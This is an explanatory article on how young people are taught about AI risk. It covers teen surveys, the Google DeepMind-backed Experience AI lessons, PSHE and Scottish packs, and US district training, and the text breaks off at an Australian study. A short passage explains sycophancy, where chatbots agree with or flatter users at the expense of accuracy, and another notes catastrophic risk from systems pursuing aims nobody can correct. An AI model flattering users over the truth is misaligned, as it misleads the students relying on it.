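# Teaching young people about AI risk: lessons, AI tutors and conflicts of interest

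## What young people are taught about AI risk, and how such teaching is judged

AI risk education is teaching about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) can cause, from a chatbot's wrong answer to a homework question to the loss of human control over very advanced systems. Schools, charities, AI companies and AI safety groups offer it to people under 18 through lesson packs, courses and, more recently, AI tutors, which are chatbots set up to teach. As a school subject it is new. More than 90% of countries offer computer science to primary or secondary students, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but AI has been added to school curricula more slowly. China and the United Arab Emirates made it compulsory only from the 2025-26 school year. In the United States, states publish guidance and some districts run their own courses.

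Students' use of AI has run well ahead of teaching about it. *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) reports a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for healthy technology use among the young. In it, 70% said they used AI tools for schoolwork, and a quarter of those users said they sometimes used an answer unchanged. Only 27% of all the teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed in class what AI is and how it works, and 26% said a teacher had discussed how to tell whether its information is accurate. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, puts use for schoolwork lower, at 54%. One in ten of all those surveyed said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

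Educators report more teaching about AI than teenagers do. Langreo (2026) reports in *Are AI Literacy Lessons Now the Norm?* that nearly 8 in 10 of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders said high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. Langreo and Baker (2026) note the mismatch in *How Teens Are Using AI*. Both groups may be right, since an educator who knows of one course in the district can answer yes even if most students there don't take it.

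The wording of the question also matters. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which Common Sense Media commissioned about six weeks before its other survey, found that 51% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 had heard from their school how to tell whether AI's information is accurate, about double the share in the later survey. The earlier survey counted any communication from the school that year, while the later one asked children to select from a list what a teacher had ever discussed in class. People tend to select fewer items from a list than they would say yes to if asked about each one separately. The true share is probably between a quarter and somewhat over half, and none of these surveys measured the length or quality of the lessons.

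### Three kinds of risk

Some of the harms that lessons cover affect the person using the AI: false answers, lost privacy, overreliance and attachment to a chatbot. Teachers can easily find evidence of these. In the survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, Common Sense Media found that 42% of daily users would find it hard to go a month without AI. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Daily users were also lonelier than children who seldom or never used AI, though a single survey cannot show whether loneliness leads to AI use or AI use leads to loneliness. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, describes children who told chatbots secrets that they would not tell their parents.

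Other harms come from people who use AI against someone else. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, and fraudsters can use the same tools to imitate a relative's voice. Saha and colleagues cite a Spanish police investigation of a 17-year-old accused of using AI to make and sell fake nude images of 16 classmates. A student can be the victim or the culprit, so a lesson has to deal with conduct as well as detection. *Common Sense Media announces new AI curriculum and survey findings*, a post from California's school boards association (CSBA), describes new lessons that include one on deepfakes and consent and one on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information.

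Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, either because someone uses it to build a weapon or because the system itself pursues aims that nobody can correct. A class cannot observe a catastrophe the way it can observe a chatbot's mistake, so the lesson has to rest on argument, expert judgement and laboratory tests of AI systems. It is also harder to say what students should do differently afterwards. Few teenagers raise the subject. Among those who told McClain and colleagues that AI would be bad for society, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and about one in ten mentioned AI as a threat or as ripe for misuse.

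### Why chatbots make things up, and why they agree

Most of the everyday harms trace back to how a language model works. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; it is the engine of a chatbot. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, to every word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the question is *x* and the answer consists of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

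P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

No term in that product measures whether a statement is true. The model's statements are usually true anyway, because the training text repeats common facts many times, such as "Paris" after "the capital of France is". For the date of an obscure battle, or a book to cite in an essay, the training text shows the form of the answer much more clearly than its content, so the model can produce a date or title that looks right but is false. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Developers have reduced hallucinations by connecting models to search engines, having them work through a problem before answering, and training them to answer "I don't know". Some hallucinations remain, and they are as fluent as the correct answers.

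Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, has a different origin. After the initial training, developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. People like agreement, so a model trained this way can learn to agree when it should object, as Saha and colleagues note. If a student asks whether a treaty dates from 1920 and shows that she hopes it does, the model may say yes even if the date is wrong. Sycophancy also undermines the popular advice to ask a chatbot whether it is sure, because the model may change its answer only because the user sounds doubtful. It may also repeat a hallucination. Any check has to come from another source, such as a textbook or the original document.

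### Teaching about AI and teaching with AI

AI risk education overlaps with AI literacy, the knowledge and habits that people need to understand, use, judge and sometimes refuse AI tools. How much an AI literacy course covers risk depends on who designs it, and a course can contain very little about harm. Langreo quotes a US Department of Education definition that lists the knowledge, skills and attitudes "required to thrive in a world influenced by AI", with critical evaluation of risks as one component. Benjamin Riley, who runs a think tank that explains how generative AI works, told Education Week that AI literacy efforts often mention the downsides only in passing and almost never conclude that a student should not use the tool.

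Learning about AI is also different from learning with it. A student who practises algebra with a chatbot is learning with AI but may learn nothing about hallucination. Common Sense Media found that 14% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use tools built for tutoring, while 68% use general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A student who is taught about AI risk by an AI tutor is learning both about AI and with it, and so relies on the same kind of system whose failings the lesson covers.

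### What students already see as risks

Students already have ideas about AI risk when they come to these lessons. For *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception*, Heilala, Sikström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 163 students at one Finnish upper secondary school of about 400. The school was taking part in a two-year project on AI in teaching. The students ticked which of 14 concerns they associated with using AI for school assignments. They also rated their own skill with AI on four questions, for a total score between 4 and 20.

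The students' most common worries were inaccurate and biased information, trouble over cheating, and learning less or becoming less critical and creative. Students who rated their skill lower were more likely to tick nearly every concern. To see which concerns went together, the researchers recorded whether each student had ticked both concerns in every possible pair. They scaled the results so that students who ticked many boxes would not dominate, then estimated how the link between each pair changed with self-rated skill, adjusting for gender and year group. More confident students more often ticked bias together with inaccuracy or with cheating, while less confident students more often ticked becoming less creative together with becoming less critical.

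This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The strongest link changed by 0.022 per point of skill, on a scale where no link can exceed 1. Fourteen concerns make 91 pairs, and the researchers kept the quarter with the largest changes, which would give 23 links even if skill made no difference. The median skill score was 17 out of 20, so the "low-competence" group included many students who thought they were fairly good. The full wording of the "cheating" item is that teachers may consider the use of AI as cheating, which is at least as much a worry about being accused as about dishonesty. Heilala and colleagues concede that a survey taken at one moment cannot show that competence shapes students' concerns.

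The checklist left out deepfakes, fraud and catastrophe, so students could not report concerns about them. To see what teenagers bring up unprompted, Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, used a language model to sort 11,083 posts about AI into eight themes. The posts were written on the Reddit forum r/teenagers between January 2023 and July 2026. Everyday and social use was the largest theme, with 37% of posts. The odds that a post concerned authenticity, meaning whether something online is real, rose by 46% a year. The odds for personal control and safety, a theme whose characteristic words included "deepfake" and "nudes", rose by 24% a year. Anyone can post on the forum and claim to be a teenager, but the posts still suggest that teenagers worry about harm by other people more than a questionnaire about schoolwork could show.

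### Which protections exist

Teaching is one of several protections, and few of the others have progressed far. Saha and colleagues drew their 100 studies, published between 2019 and 2026, mostly from conferences on how people use computers. They listed each risk to young people, matched it with any measure against it, and recorded how far that measure had progressed.

| Furthest stage reached | Measures (52) | Pairings of a measure with a risk (80) | Risks (36) |
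|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed only | 24 | 40 | 11 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Built | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Tested | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| No measure found | – | – | 5 |

The paper is not quite consistent, since its discussion elsewhere counts 34 risks and identifies only one, companies' reuse of children's data for other purposes, as having no countermeasure. On either count, researchers have tested a response to fewer than a third of the risks they have identified. Many of the evaluations measured technical performance, such as how accurately a filter sorts messages, and not whether any child came to less harm. No study tested a safeguard after young users had time to find a way round it. None of the 100 studies covered financial exploitation, which a lesson on fraud would address, and none of the review's nine categories of risk deals with catastrophe.

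Like the filters, lessons have not been shown to reduce harm. Saha and colleagues write that activities about privacy improved children's knowledge and the precautions they said they took, but that the results did not show that the children came to less harm later.

### How to tell whether a lesson worked

Asking students what they learned is the easiest way to judge a lesson, but their answers are a poor guide to what they know. In the survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, Common Sense Media asked whether AI can tell true things from false ones and counted "no" as correct. Overall, 35% of the children answered correctly, compared with 37% of those who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot (25% compared with 15%), but they did no better on the questions.

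A knowledge test is harder to bluff than a self-rating, but its questions can be too blunt. If a test asks whether chatbots can recognise false statements, a child who has watched one do so has some reason to answer yes, since current chatbots correctly reject many of them. The child needs to know that a chatbot can still get this wrong. Observing what students do is a more direct way to judge whether the teaching has worked. A researcher can give them a chatbot's answer containing errors and count how many they catch, or see whether they check a second source without being told to. Such studies cost more than tests, and few follow students for long enough to see whether the habit lasts.

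Any measure of a lesson's effect needs a comparison. A pre-post study measures the same students before and after the lesson, often without a comparison group. Scores can then rise because students have seen the questions before, because AI was in the news that month, or because they have worked out which answers the teacher wants. A randomised trial assigns the lesson by chance, so news and practice affect both groups alike and a difference at the end can be attributed to the teaching. Because classmates talk to each other, schools usually have to randomise whole classes. Twenty classes of 25 then give much less information than 500 students randomised individually.

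Researchers often report the difference in standard deviations, so as to compare results from different tests. The standard deviation is the usual spread of students' scores around the average, and the effect is

(average with the lesson − average without it) ÷ standard deviation.

If the class with the lesson averages 63, the class without it averages 60, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) is 15 points, the effect is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would lift the same student to about the 69th. Results in this unit are not always comparable, because a test written around the lesson will show a larger effect than a broad examination, and a gain from a pre-post study includes the effects of everything else that happened between the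 two tests.

### Who gains from the result

Somebody also chooses what counts as success, and the choice is not neutral. Riley might call a lesson a success if it leads students to use chatbots less, while a company that sells chatbots has reason to prefer a measure of confident use. A conflict of interest exists when whoever shapes the teaching gains from a particular result. Such a conflict is a reason to check whether the teaching is slanted, though it does not prove that it is.

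Conflicts of interest in AI risk education take two forms, which need different checks. One is that a company may pay for the lesson, just as AI companies now pay for teacher training. The company could then influence which topics are covered, what is left out and who is held responsible for harm, such as the careless user or the developer. Anyone can check for this influence by reading the materials, which are the same for every class.

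Lessons may also come from a company's AI tutor. Its answers vary from one student to the next and can change when the company updates the model, so no school can read them all beforehand. An evaluator has to ask the tutor many questions, including some about the company itself, and repeat them after each update. Even if the tutor is perfectly fair, students get used to asking that company's chatbot.

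Saha and colleagues found one proposal that addresses funding, in which platforms would pay for young people's safety services but an independent body would govern them, so that paying gave the platforms no control. This would do little about a slanted AI tutor. Organisations other than companies also have a stake. Common Sense Media, which published figures on how little schools teach about AI, also publishes lessons on AI, and CSBA's post announced the survey and the new curriculum together.

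## Experience AI: safety lessons from a charity and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped to write and pay for Experience AI, a widely used set of school lessons about AI. The programme belongs to the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that teaches young people computing. The two organisations started work on it in 2022 and released the first lessons in April 2023. Since then, according to the foundation's *Experience AI Global impact report* (2026), people in more than 180 countries have downloaded the materials over 700,000 times, and local partners have trained more than 30,000 teachers. The foundation's figure of 2.9 million young people is an estimate of how many students those teachers could reach, at nearly 100 each, not a count of students who have had the lessons.

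The programme includes a unit on AI safety for ages 11 to 14. The Raspberry Pi Foundation announced the unit in *Helping young people navigate AI safely*, which adopts the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of AI safety: understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. The unit is much narrower. It covers privacy and media literacy, two familiar themes of online safety lessons, and how AI changes them.

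### The three sessions

Teachers can run the three sessions in any order. Each begins with a general explanation of what AI is. According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Educator guide AI safety*, this should correct the misconceptions that AI is a futuristic technology with no bearing on students' lives and that it means robots that will replace humans. Students then watch a video that lasts only a couple of minutes, according to *AI Safety resources from the Raspberry Pi Foundation*, a review in the teachers' magazine Teachwire. Finally, the teacher chooses from two activities and a list of discussion questions.

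"Your data and AI" is the session on privacy, and it is meant to help students notice how much personal data they already give to AI applications. The video contrasts two kinds of software. In a rule-based system, a programmer writes every rule, such as one that sends any email with a certain phrase to the spam folder. A data-driven system finds patterns in examples, as when a video app uses millions of viewing histories to work out what to recommend next. The difference matters for privacy because a person's data can change how a data-driven system behaves, both for them and for other people.

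In the activity "Data detective", students receive a worksheet and the terms and conditions of a made-up social media platform. They read the terms to find out how the platform uses and shares personal data, and consider what that means for its users. The teacher can then ask a discussion question about the students' own habits, such as how often they read the terms before signing up to an app. By the end, students should be able to explain the difference between the two kinds of system, evaluate what they share, and say what fairness, transparency and accountability they expect from an app that uses their data.

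"Media literacy in the age of AI" is about misinformation. Students learn that anyone can now produce convincing text, images or video from a short written request, that misinformation is much older than AI, and that AI tools can also help combat it. In the activity "Action plan", students think about how AI influences what they come across online, then decide whether to share, double-check or ignore each of several fictional pieces of online information. Afterwards they should be able to describe the kinds of media that AI can generate, judge how this changes the need to check before sharing, and say what they expect of social platforms.

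Checking before sharing is a sensible rule to teach because it does not depend on spotting a fake by eye. But the session is mostly about what other people post. A chatbot's false answer to a student's own question comes up less directly, for instance when the class discusses how to advise someone who wants AI to help outline an essay, and "hallucination" is not on the session's list of key words.

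In the third session, "Using AI tools responsibly", students consider how marketing and the media present AI as if it were human, and why it is risky to see software as something that thinks and feels. For the activity "My AI principles", they look at existing guidelines on AI, write their own principles for using it, turn these into a poster and discuss them as a group. By the end, they should be able to list their own responsibilities, say what they expect from a developer who releases a tool that young people use, and use AI as a help without letting it replace their own critical thinking.

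### Why videos, paper activities and discussion

Few schools have a specialist who can teach about AI, and the foundation wrote the unit for teachers without a technical background. The video gives every class the same explanation, whatever the teacher knows. The activities are "unplugged" (done without screens), so a teacher can run them in an ordinary classroom or a youth club. They also follow a theory of learning in which the teacher unpacks a technical idea, lets students work on it in a familiar setting, and then returns to the technical idea. "Data detective" uses the small print of an app to teach the idea of a data-driven system.

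Discussion suits smaller and less formal groups, including families at dinner. It also lets the adult choose topics by age. For example, the foundation says a teacher might raise sexual deepfakes with a 14-year-old but not with an 11-year-old. In one of several formats in its guide, students go to different parts of the room depending on whether they agree, partly agree, partly disagree or disagree with a statement. A few explain their choice, and anyone who has changed their mind can move. Discussing fake images may lead a student to reveal that they have been targeted, so the guide recommends ground rules, an anonymous question box and fictional characters. Most of this advice comes from the PSHE Association, an English charity for personal, social, health and economic education.

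Another advantage is that no one has to use a chatbot. In *Understanding AI* (2026), the teacher guidance for its own lessons, the PSHE Association notes that generative AI in the UK is usually restricted to people aged 13 and over who have a parent's permission. This would exclude the younger half of the unit's age group. The disadvantage is that students never see a chatbot get something wrong, so they have to recognise the problem in real use after studying it only on paper.

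### The Romanian pilot

In December 2024 the foundation's Romanian partner, Asociația Techsoup, tried out the unit with eight computer science teachers in eight village and small-town schools. They taught about 340 students aged 13 to 18, many of them older than the age group the foundation had designed the lessons for. Romania was a hard place to start. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Teaching AI safety* (2025), written by Techsoup, cites a 2023 international study in which 40% of Romanian students fell below the lowest level of computer skills.

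Techsoup first went through the plans with the teachers in online meetings and phone calls and helped them adapt the sessions to their classes. Its staff observed two lessons, interviewed all eight teachers and collected students' views in focus groups and surveys. The teachers rated the materials as very effective and liked getting them free and ready to use. One said the lesson had been a wake-up call for her because she hardly used such tools herself. Most students in the focus groups admitted using language models for most of their homework, and students said they had few adults to talk to about it. "I had never questioned AI, as long as it did my homework," one said. Another had learned what clicking "Accept all" involves and now thought twice before giving away data.

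Techsoup interviewed the teachers partly to learn what they found hard, but it doesn't report any difficulties. It also says that feedback from the pilot went into the materials and the advice to teachers, but it gives no example of a change and no figures from the student surveys. This is a pity, because another school could learn more from one activity that didn't work than from general praise.

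The pilot shows that teachers in small schools, with some help beforehand, can run these lessons and that students will talk openly in them. It cannot show that students learned anything, because nobody tested their knowledge or observed their habits before and after, and there was no comparison group. Only two lessons were observed, out of at least 24 if each teacher taught all three sessions. The teachers were enthusiasts who had agreed to take part, and Techsoup both supported them and evaluated the result. A better test would not have cost much more. Half of the classes could have had the lessons in December and the other half in January, with all the students taking a short test in between, for example on finding the risky clauses in an unfamiliar app's terms. That design would have measured learning, although with so few classes it could have detected only a large effect.

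Techsoup nevertheless translated the lessons and created four online courses for teachers. More than 700 teachers had completed the courses when Outsourcing Today published *Techsoup, in partnership with the Raspberry Pi Foundation, launches free educational resources*.

In the Raspberry Pi Foundation's survey of 23,985 students across Experience AI as a whole, 87% agreed that they knew more about the benefits and risks of AI. But these students were rating their own learning, and Common Sense Media's survey showed that such ratings are a poor guide to what students know. The foundation is now testing a way to collect data from student assessments.

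### Three other sets of lessons

The PSHE Association's seven lessons are for students aged roughly 9 to 11 and 13 to 15. They came out in 2026, shortly before teaching about the risks of chatbots and deepfakes became compulsory in September (*AI, PSHE and your role*, 2026). Morgan Briggs, an AI ethics researcher, advised on them. The association names no outside funder for the lessons and makes them available only to its members. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, supported a different set, which the association announced in *New deepfake lessons to help safeguard children against AI-generated sexual imagery* (2026).

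In *What is an AI chatbot?* (2026), a PSHE Association lesson for younger children, the class meets Billy, a 13-year-old who has seen an advert for a chatbot "friend". The children look at four of his exchanges with it. In the first, the chatbot tells Billy he is good at everything, although it cannot know him. In the second, it sends him to a support website for adults. In the third, it uses questions and emojis to keep him talking, and the teacher explains that this gathers data and makes money for the company. In the last, it entertains him and offers more. The children write Billy a note with three things to consider, then sort cards such as "always available" and "sometimes disagrees with me" into two overlapping hoops, one for chatbots and one for human friends.

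*Children's Rights & AI*, a Scottish pack for children of about 9 to 11, has six lessons built around children's rights. The children discuss how incomplete data leads to unfair results, what apps do with personal data, and where AI should and should not be used in schools. The pack lists its makers as the Scottish AI Alliance, the charity Children's Parliament and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Scotland's education secretary wrote the foreword. The pack names no funder, but the alliance and the institute are publicly backed, and no AI company is among the makers.

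Google also has its own school assembly on AI, as part of its online safety programme, Be Internet Legends. AI researchers, online safety specialists and educators helped develop it, and Google tested it in eight schools. Google reports in *"Understanding AI" assembly helps pupils prepare for a digital future* that it streamed the event live to 152 schools and 22,800 students. The student figure is probably an estimate, since it works out to exactly 150 per school. Children learn to recognise AI in everyday things such as voice assistants and traffic lights, question what it generates, and check apps' age ratings.

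The table compares the four. Its entries for the Scottish pack and the assembly come from their makers' summaries, so a dash there means only that the summary doesn't mention the topic.

| Topic | Experience AI safety unit | PSHE lessons | Scottish pack | Google assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| False answers | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
| Overreliance | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
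| Companion chatbots | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Duties of developers | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
| Catastrophic risk | – | – | – | – |

Some of the "partly" entries need explaining. The Experience AI unit teaches students not to treat software as if it had feelings, which is relevant to companion chatbots, but none of the guide's activities are about those apps. The PSHE lessons deal mainly with the duties of organisations that use AI. For example, in the PSHE Association's *What are the limitations of generative AI?* (2026), teenagers advise Marta, who works for a youth charity, on privacy, bias and staff training before she adopts a new tool.

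### Whether Google's involvement shows

A reader looking for Google's influence on the guide would probably look first at how it treats money. Children who study Billy's case learn that a chatbot's friendly manner keeps people engaged and so earns its maker more money. Experience AI students discuss why their data is valuable to companies, but the guide doesn't say as bluntly that their time and attachment are valuable too. Google makes a chatbot, Gemini, so it would have little reason to want that lesson taught.

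The unit also tends to assume that students will use AI. Students discuss what advice to give someone who wants an AI tool to make a poster or write an essay. A student could answer "don't", but none of the unit's learning objectives is about deciding whether to use AI at all. Marta, by contrast, has to consider whether she can save time without generative AI. In another PSHE Association lesson, *How does AI affect our daily lives?* (2026), students advise a headteacher who may buy software to mark schoolwork, and weigh the time saved against biased feedback, energy use and teachers knowing less about their students' progress. Benjamin Riley complains that AI literacy efforts hardly ever end in a decision not to use the tool. His complaint applies more to the Experience AI unit than to these two lessons.

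The partnership also brings Google prestige. A Google DeepMind director writes in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's impact report that the company is proud that the programme's materials feature its research and role models. The chatbot that answers teachers' questions on the Experience AI website runs on Gemini. One English head of computing told the foundation that it was "really reassuring" to get lessons from Google DeepMind and the foundation, because she knew she was giving students the right messages. DeepMind's scientists can vouch for a lesson's technical accuracy, but their involvement doesn't show whether the lesson leaves out something inconvenient to Google.

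However, the unit is the strongest of the four on the duties of companies. Every session has an objective about the fairness, accountability and transparency that students should expect from an AI application, a social platform or a developer. Google's description of its own assembly includes nothing comparable. If Google had dictated the unit, it would probably look more like the assembly, although an assembly is shorter and has less room for such objectives.

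Catastrophic risk, the most obvious omission, is missing from all four sets of lessons, including the two made without a company, so educators' views of what suits these ages are a more likely explanation than Google's involvement. (Other groups do offer lessons on it, mostly for older teenagers.) The Experience AI unit's statement that AI models do not think or have motives of their own is not particular to Google either, since the PSHE Association teaches much the same. The statement is a good reply to a child who believes that a chatbot likes her, but it prepares students poorly for the argument that a system could pursue a harmful goal without any human-like wish to do so. A teacher of older students would have to distinguish having human-like motives from pursuing a goal.

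The gap on companion chatbots also has a plausible innocent explanation. The foundation had the unit ready for its pilot in December 2024, while the PSHE Association wrote its lessons to meet statutory guidance from 2025, which mentions chatbots and "fake intimacy". However, the association's guidance cites a 2023 report on companion chatbots, so the subject was already known when the foundation was writing the unit.

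The PSHE lessons are not a neutral standard either, because they are slanted against companies. They teach children that chatbots are designed always to agree so that companies make more money. But current chatbots often contradict their users. When they do flatter, this can be an unplanned result of training on people's preferences, even if a company then profits from it.

The foundation writes more about expertise than about independence. It says it began with research from its own centre for computing education, which supplied a framework for balancing social and ethical questions with how AI works. The rule against describing AI in human terms is one of the design principles it developed from research. It also says DeepMind's scientists and engineers made sure the lessons reflected the state of the field and the ethical foundations of modern AI. New funders are joining, including the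 Broadcom and Infosys foundations, which may reduce the reliance on Google, though Broadcom and Infosys are technology companies too. A school would most need to know who decides if the charity and the company disagree about a lesson, but the impact report does not cover this.

On balance, Google's interest is easier to see in how the lessons are framed than in which topics they cover. Students learn to make demands of companies, but hardly ever to turn a product down. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's materials are not quite consistent on this. In the educator guide, the first objective of the third session is to choose AI tools that students might want to use. On the session's web page, *Using AI tools responsibly*, it is to explain that AI applications are tools that people need to use responsibly.

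Outsiders can now check the framing more directly, because the foundation has begun to separate the lessons it developed with Google DeepMind from those it developed alone. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI Safety Manager Challenge* is labelled "developed independently". In it, students assess a proposed AI app for fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and security, then decide whether to approve it. In "AI Business Boss", an activity from the unit made with DeepMind, they invent an AI product with good data practices and pitch it to an investor. Both are reasonable exercises, and one pair proves little, but only the charity's own lesson allows students to correctly conclude that the product should not be released.

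## Teaching students to catch chatbots' mistakes: district courses and two classroom studies

Training in Charleston County, South Carolina, starts with an AI tool's mistake, whereas students can finish the Experience AI safety unit without seeing a chatbot make one. At a summer event for teachers and principals, the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to "create a map of the world" and projected the result. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and gave dozens of other countries misspelled or meaningless names. Bickerstaff runs AI for Education, which trains teachers and students and helps schools write AI policies. She recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants "kids not to over trust these tools".

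In *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, Gecker and Bynum (2026) reported the event for the Associated Press as an example of a wider change. American public schools at first tried to ban AI, but a growing number now encourage students to experiment with it in class, partly so that they see its flaws.

### Charleston's course and Utah's training

Charleston's school district, the second largest in South Carolina, has 50,000 students. Thirty-seven states have published AI guidance for schools, but South Carolina has not, so the district wrote its own policy with help from AI for Education. In focus groups, teachers and students said they were figuring out AI on their own and wanted clear rules. Training for both groups began in the 2026-27 school year, partly online and partly in person. Gecker and Bynum say the student course is for middle and high schools, but AI for Education, in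 *Charleston County SD Partnership in the News*, promises training for every student from second grade (about age seven) up.

The student course covers tasks students already give chatbots, such as helping with a research paper. A chatbot may respond with wildly wrong information, including studies that do not exist, with complete certainty. The course tells students to "Always verify any factual information you get from GenAI", especially for classwork. A student can fairly easily catch an invented study by searching for its title, but checking whether a real study supports the chatbot's claim takes longer because someone has to read it. The course also advises students to keep personal information out of the conversation, because companies can store what users type, train models on it and possibly leak it.

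Ray Knauer, a high school teacher who attended the summer training, plans to discuss examples of bias and hallucination in his research class. He told Gecker and Bynum that teachers were still looking for a balance between scaring students away from AI and encouraging them to run to it.

Utah trains teachers across the state. In 2024 its board of education appointed Matt Winters as its AI specialist, the first full-time post of that kind in any state. Government Technology reported that the programme initially had funding to train about 2,600 teachers, a tenth of the total, and aimed to reach half. By August 2026, according to Gecker and Bynum, Winters had led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year. They call this almost a third of Utah's public school teachers, though it is a quarter of the 28,000 educators that the state board counts. A team of eight also travelled the state and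 held more than 150 sessions, paid for by a $500,000 grant. Winters told EdTech Magazine (2025) that the money came from Intermountain Healthcare, a local health provider.

*Artificial Intelligence for K-12 Education* (2025), a flyer from the Utah State Board of Education, describes teacher training that starts with how AI works and covers bias, hallucinations, ethics and privacy. The first session lasts an hour. Teachers can then take an online course of two to three hours and design an "AI infused lesson plan". Those who completed the programme might receive a $200 grant. The lesson plan requirement seems to allow lessons that use AI without questioning it.

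The state board also has an interest in students using AI. It announced in *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* that Google's chatbot would be available to about 680,000 students from the 2026-27 school year, though each district can decline it. Winters trains teachers, negotiates discounts on AI tools for schools, and warns against blanket bans. His office would be in an awkward position if the training persuaded teachers to keep chatbots out of the classroom. Intermountain Healthcare doesn't sell chatbots and has no such obvious stake.

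Utah's figures all count teachers and sessions. They show impressive reach for a small team, but they don't measure whether any student now checks what a chatbot tells them.

### Why show students a mistake?

The map demonstration shows students a ridiculous mistake because someone who has seen a chatbot give only fluent, correct answers has little reason to doubt the next one. People also remember such a mistake better than a warning.

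The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how likely an answer is to be right. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), which analyzed students' conversations with ChatGPT during quizzes, reports 46 cases in which students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly on their own. There were fewer cases in which they followed an incorrect suggestion.

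A lesson on chatbots' mistakes therefore needs to do more than lower trust. A rough way to see whether it has improved students' judgement is to calculate

gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

Suppose a student accepts 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If a lesson lowers the two figures to 70% and 50%, the gap is unchanged. She now accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones, and whether she is better off depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites research in which AI literacy reduced people's trust in medical AI. The researchers called this "informed skepticism", but trust could also fall without people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

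The map demonstration risks producing the uninformed kind because it uses a picture. Image generators have often drawn lettering as part of the picture, so a misspelled label is weak evidence of how well a chatbot writes. A student who later asks a chatbot to list the countries of Africa will probably get a well-spelled list, and she may decide that the trainer was exaggerating.

### When mistakes stop looking like mistakes

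The main objection to such lessons is that visible errors are disappearing. In June 2026, Meow Apps, a software developer, asked several image generators for the same pictures, including a map of the Japanese town of Onomichi. A Google model from August 2025 drew an attractive map with squiggles for labels. When Meow Apps repeated the comparison in August 2026, a newer Google model from February 2026 produced correct labels. This was one developer's informal test, but it suggests that the map demonstration already depended on the choice of tool, and that a teacher who uses a good one may get a map with no obvious errors to show the class.

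If students learn that AI's mistakes look like misspelled labels such as "Sopth", they might assume that a neatly labelled map is correct. That would be worse than the lesson quickly becoming outdated, which is only a nuisance.

The US State Department provided an example four days after Bickerstaff spoke in Charleston on 22 July, a date given in the caption of an Associated Press photograph, *Education AI Literacy* (2026). At an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro, American officials showed a map of Africa that named six countries, and all six names pointed to the wrong place, as Hansler (2026) reported in *State Department says it made an unfortunate error*. According to Semafor's *US State Dept mislabels every country on Africa map*, the map showed Nigeria as landlocked and put Mozambique in the Horn of Africa. Reuters found a watermark from OpenAI's tools in the image, according to The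 Jerusalem Post (2026). The names were readable, so checking an atlas would have exposed the errors, but looking for garbled text would not. One reader of *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, did check an atlas and concluded that the coloured areas were probably river basins.

Defenders of error-based lessons can reply that the map is only an introduction, and that students keep the habit of checking, which works on any kind of error. Charleston's rule about verifying facts encourages this habit. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on three things a study could test: whether the lesson changes what students do, whether the change carries over to mistakes they haven't seen before, and whether it lasts.

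Better chatbots also make the habit of checking harder to keep, though current models still hallucinate, some much more often than others. If one answer in ten is wrong, a student who checks ten answers will find about one mistake, but if one in 200 is wrong, she could check for weeks and find nothing. Few teenagers will keep checking if they never find a mistake. "Always verify" may therefore be a worse long-term rule than "verify what would matter if it were wrong", which takes less work and doesn't depend on students regularly finding errors.

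### Day of AI Australia: what students said about themselves

Day of AI Australia is a charity that gives schools free lessons about AI. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, evaluated its one-day workshops in three government schools in New South Wales, two of them girls' schools. The students were aged 12 to 17, and all had a lesson on how AI learns from data, in which they experimented with AI models, and another on ethics, bias and misinformation. Depending on the school's timetable, they then had either two safety lessons, on privacy, deepfakes and recognising AI-generated content, or one lesson on careers. The results therefore include some students who did not have the safety lessons.

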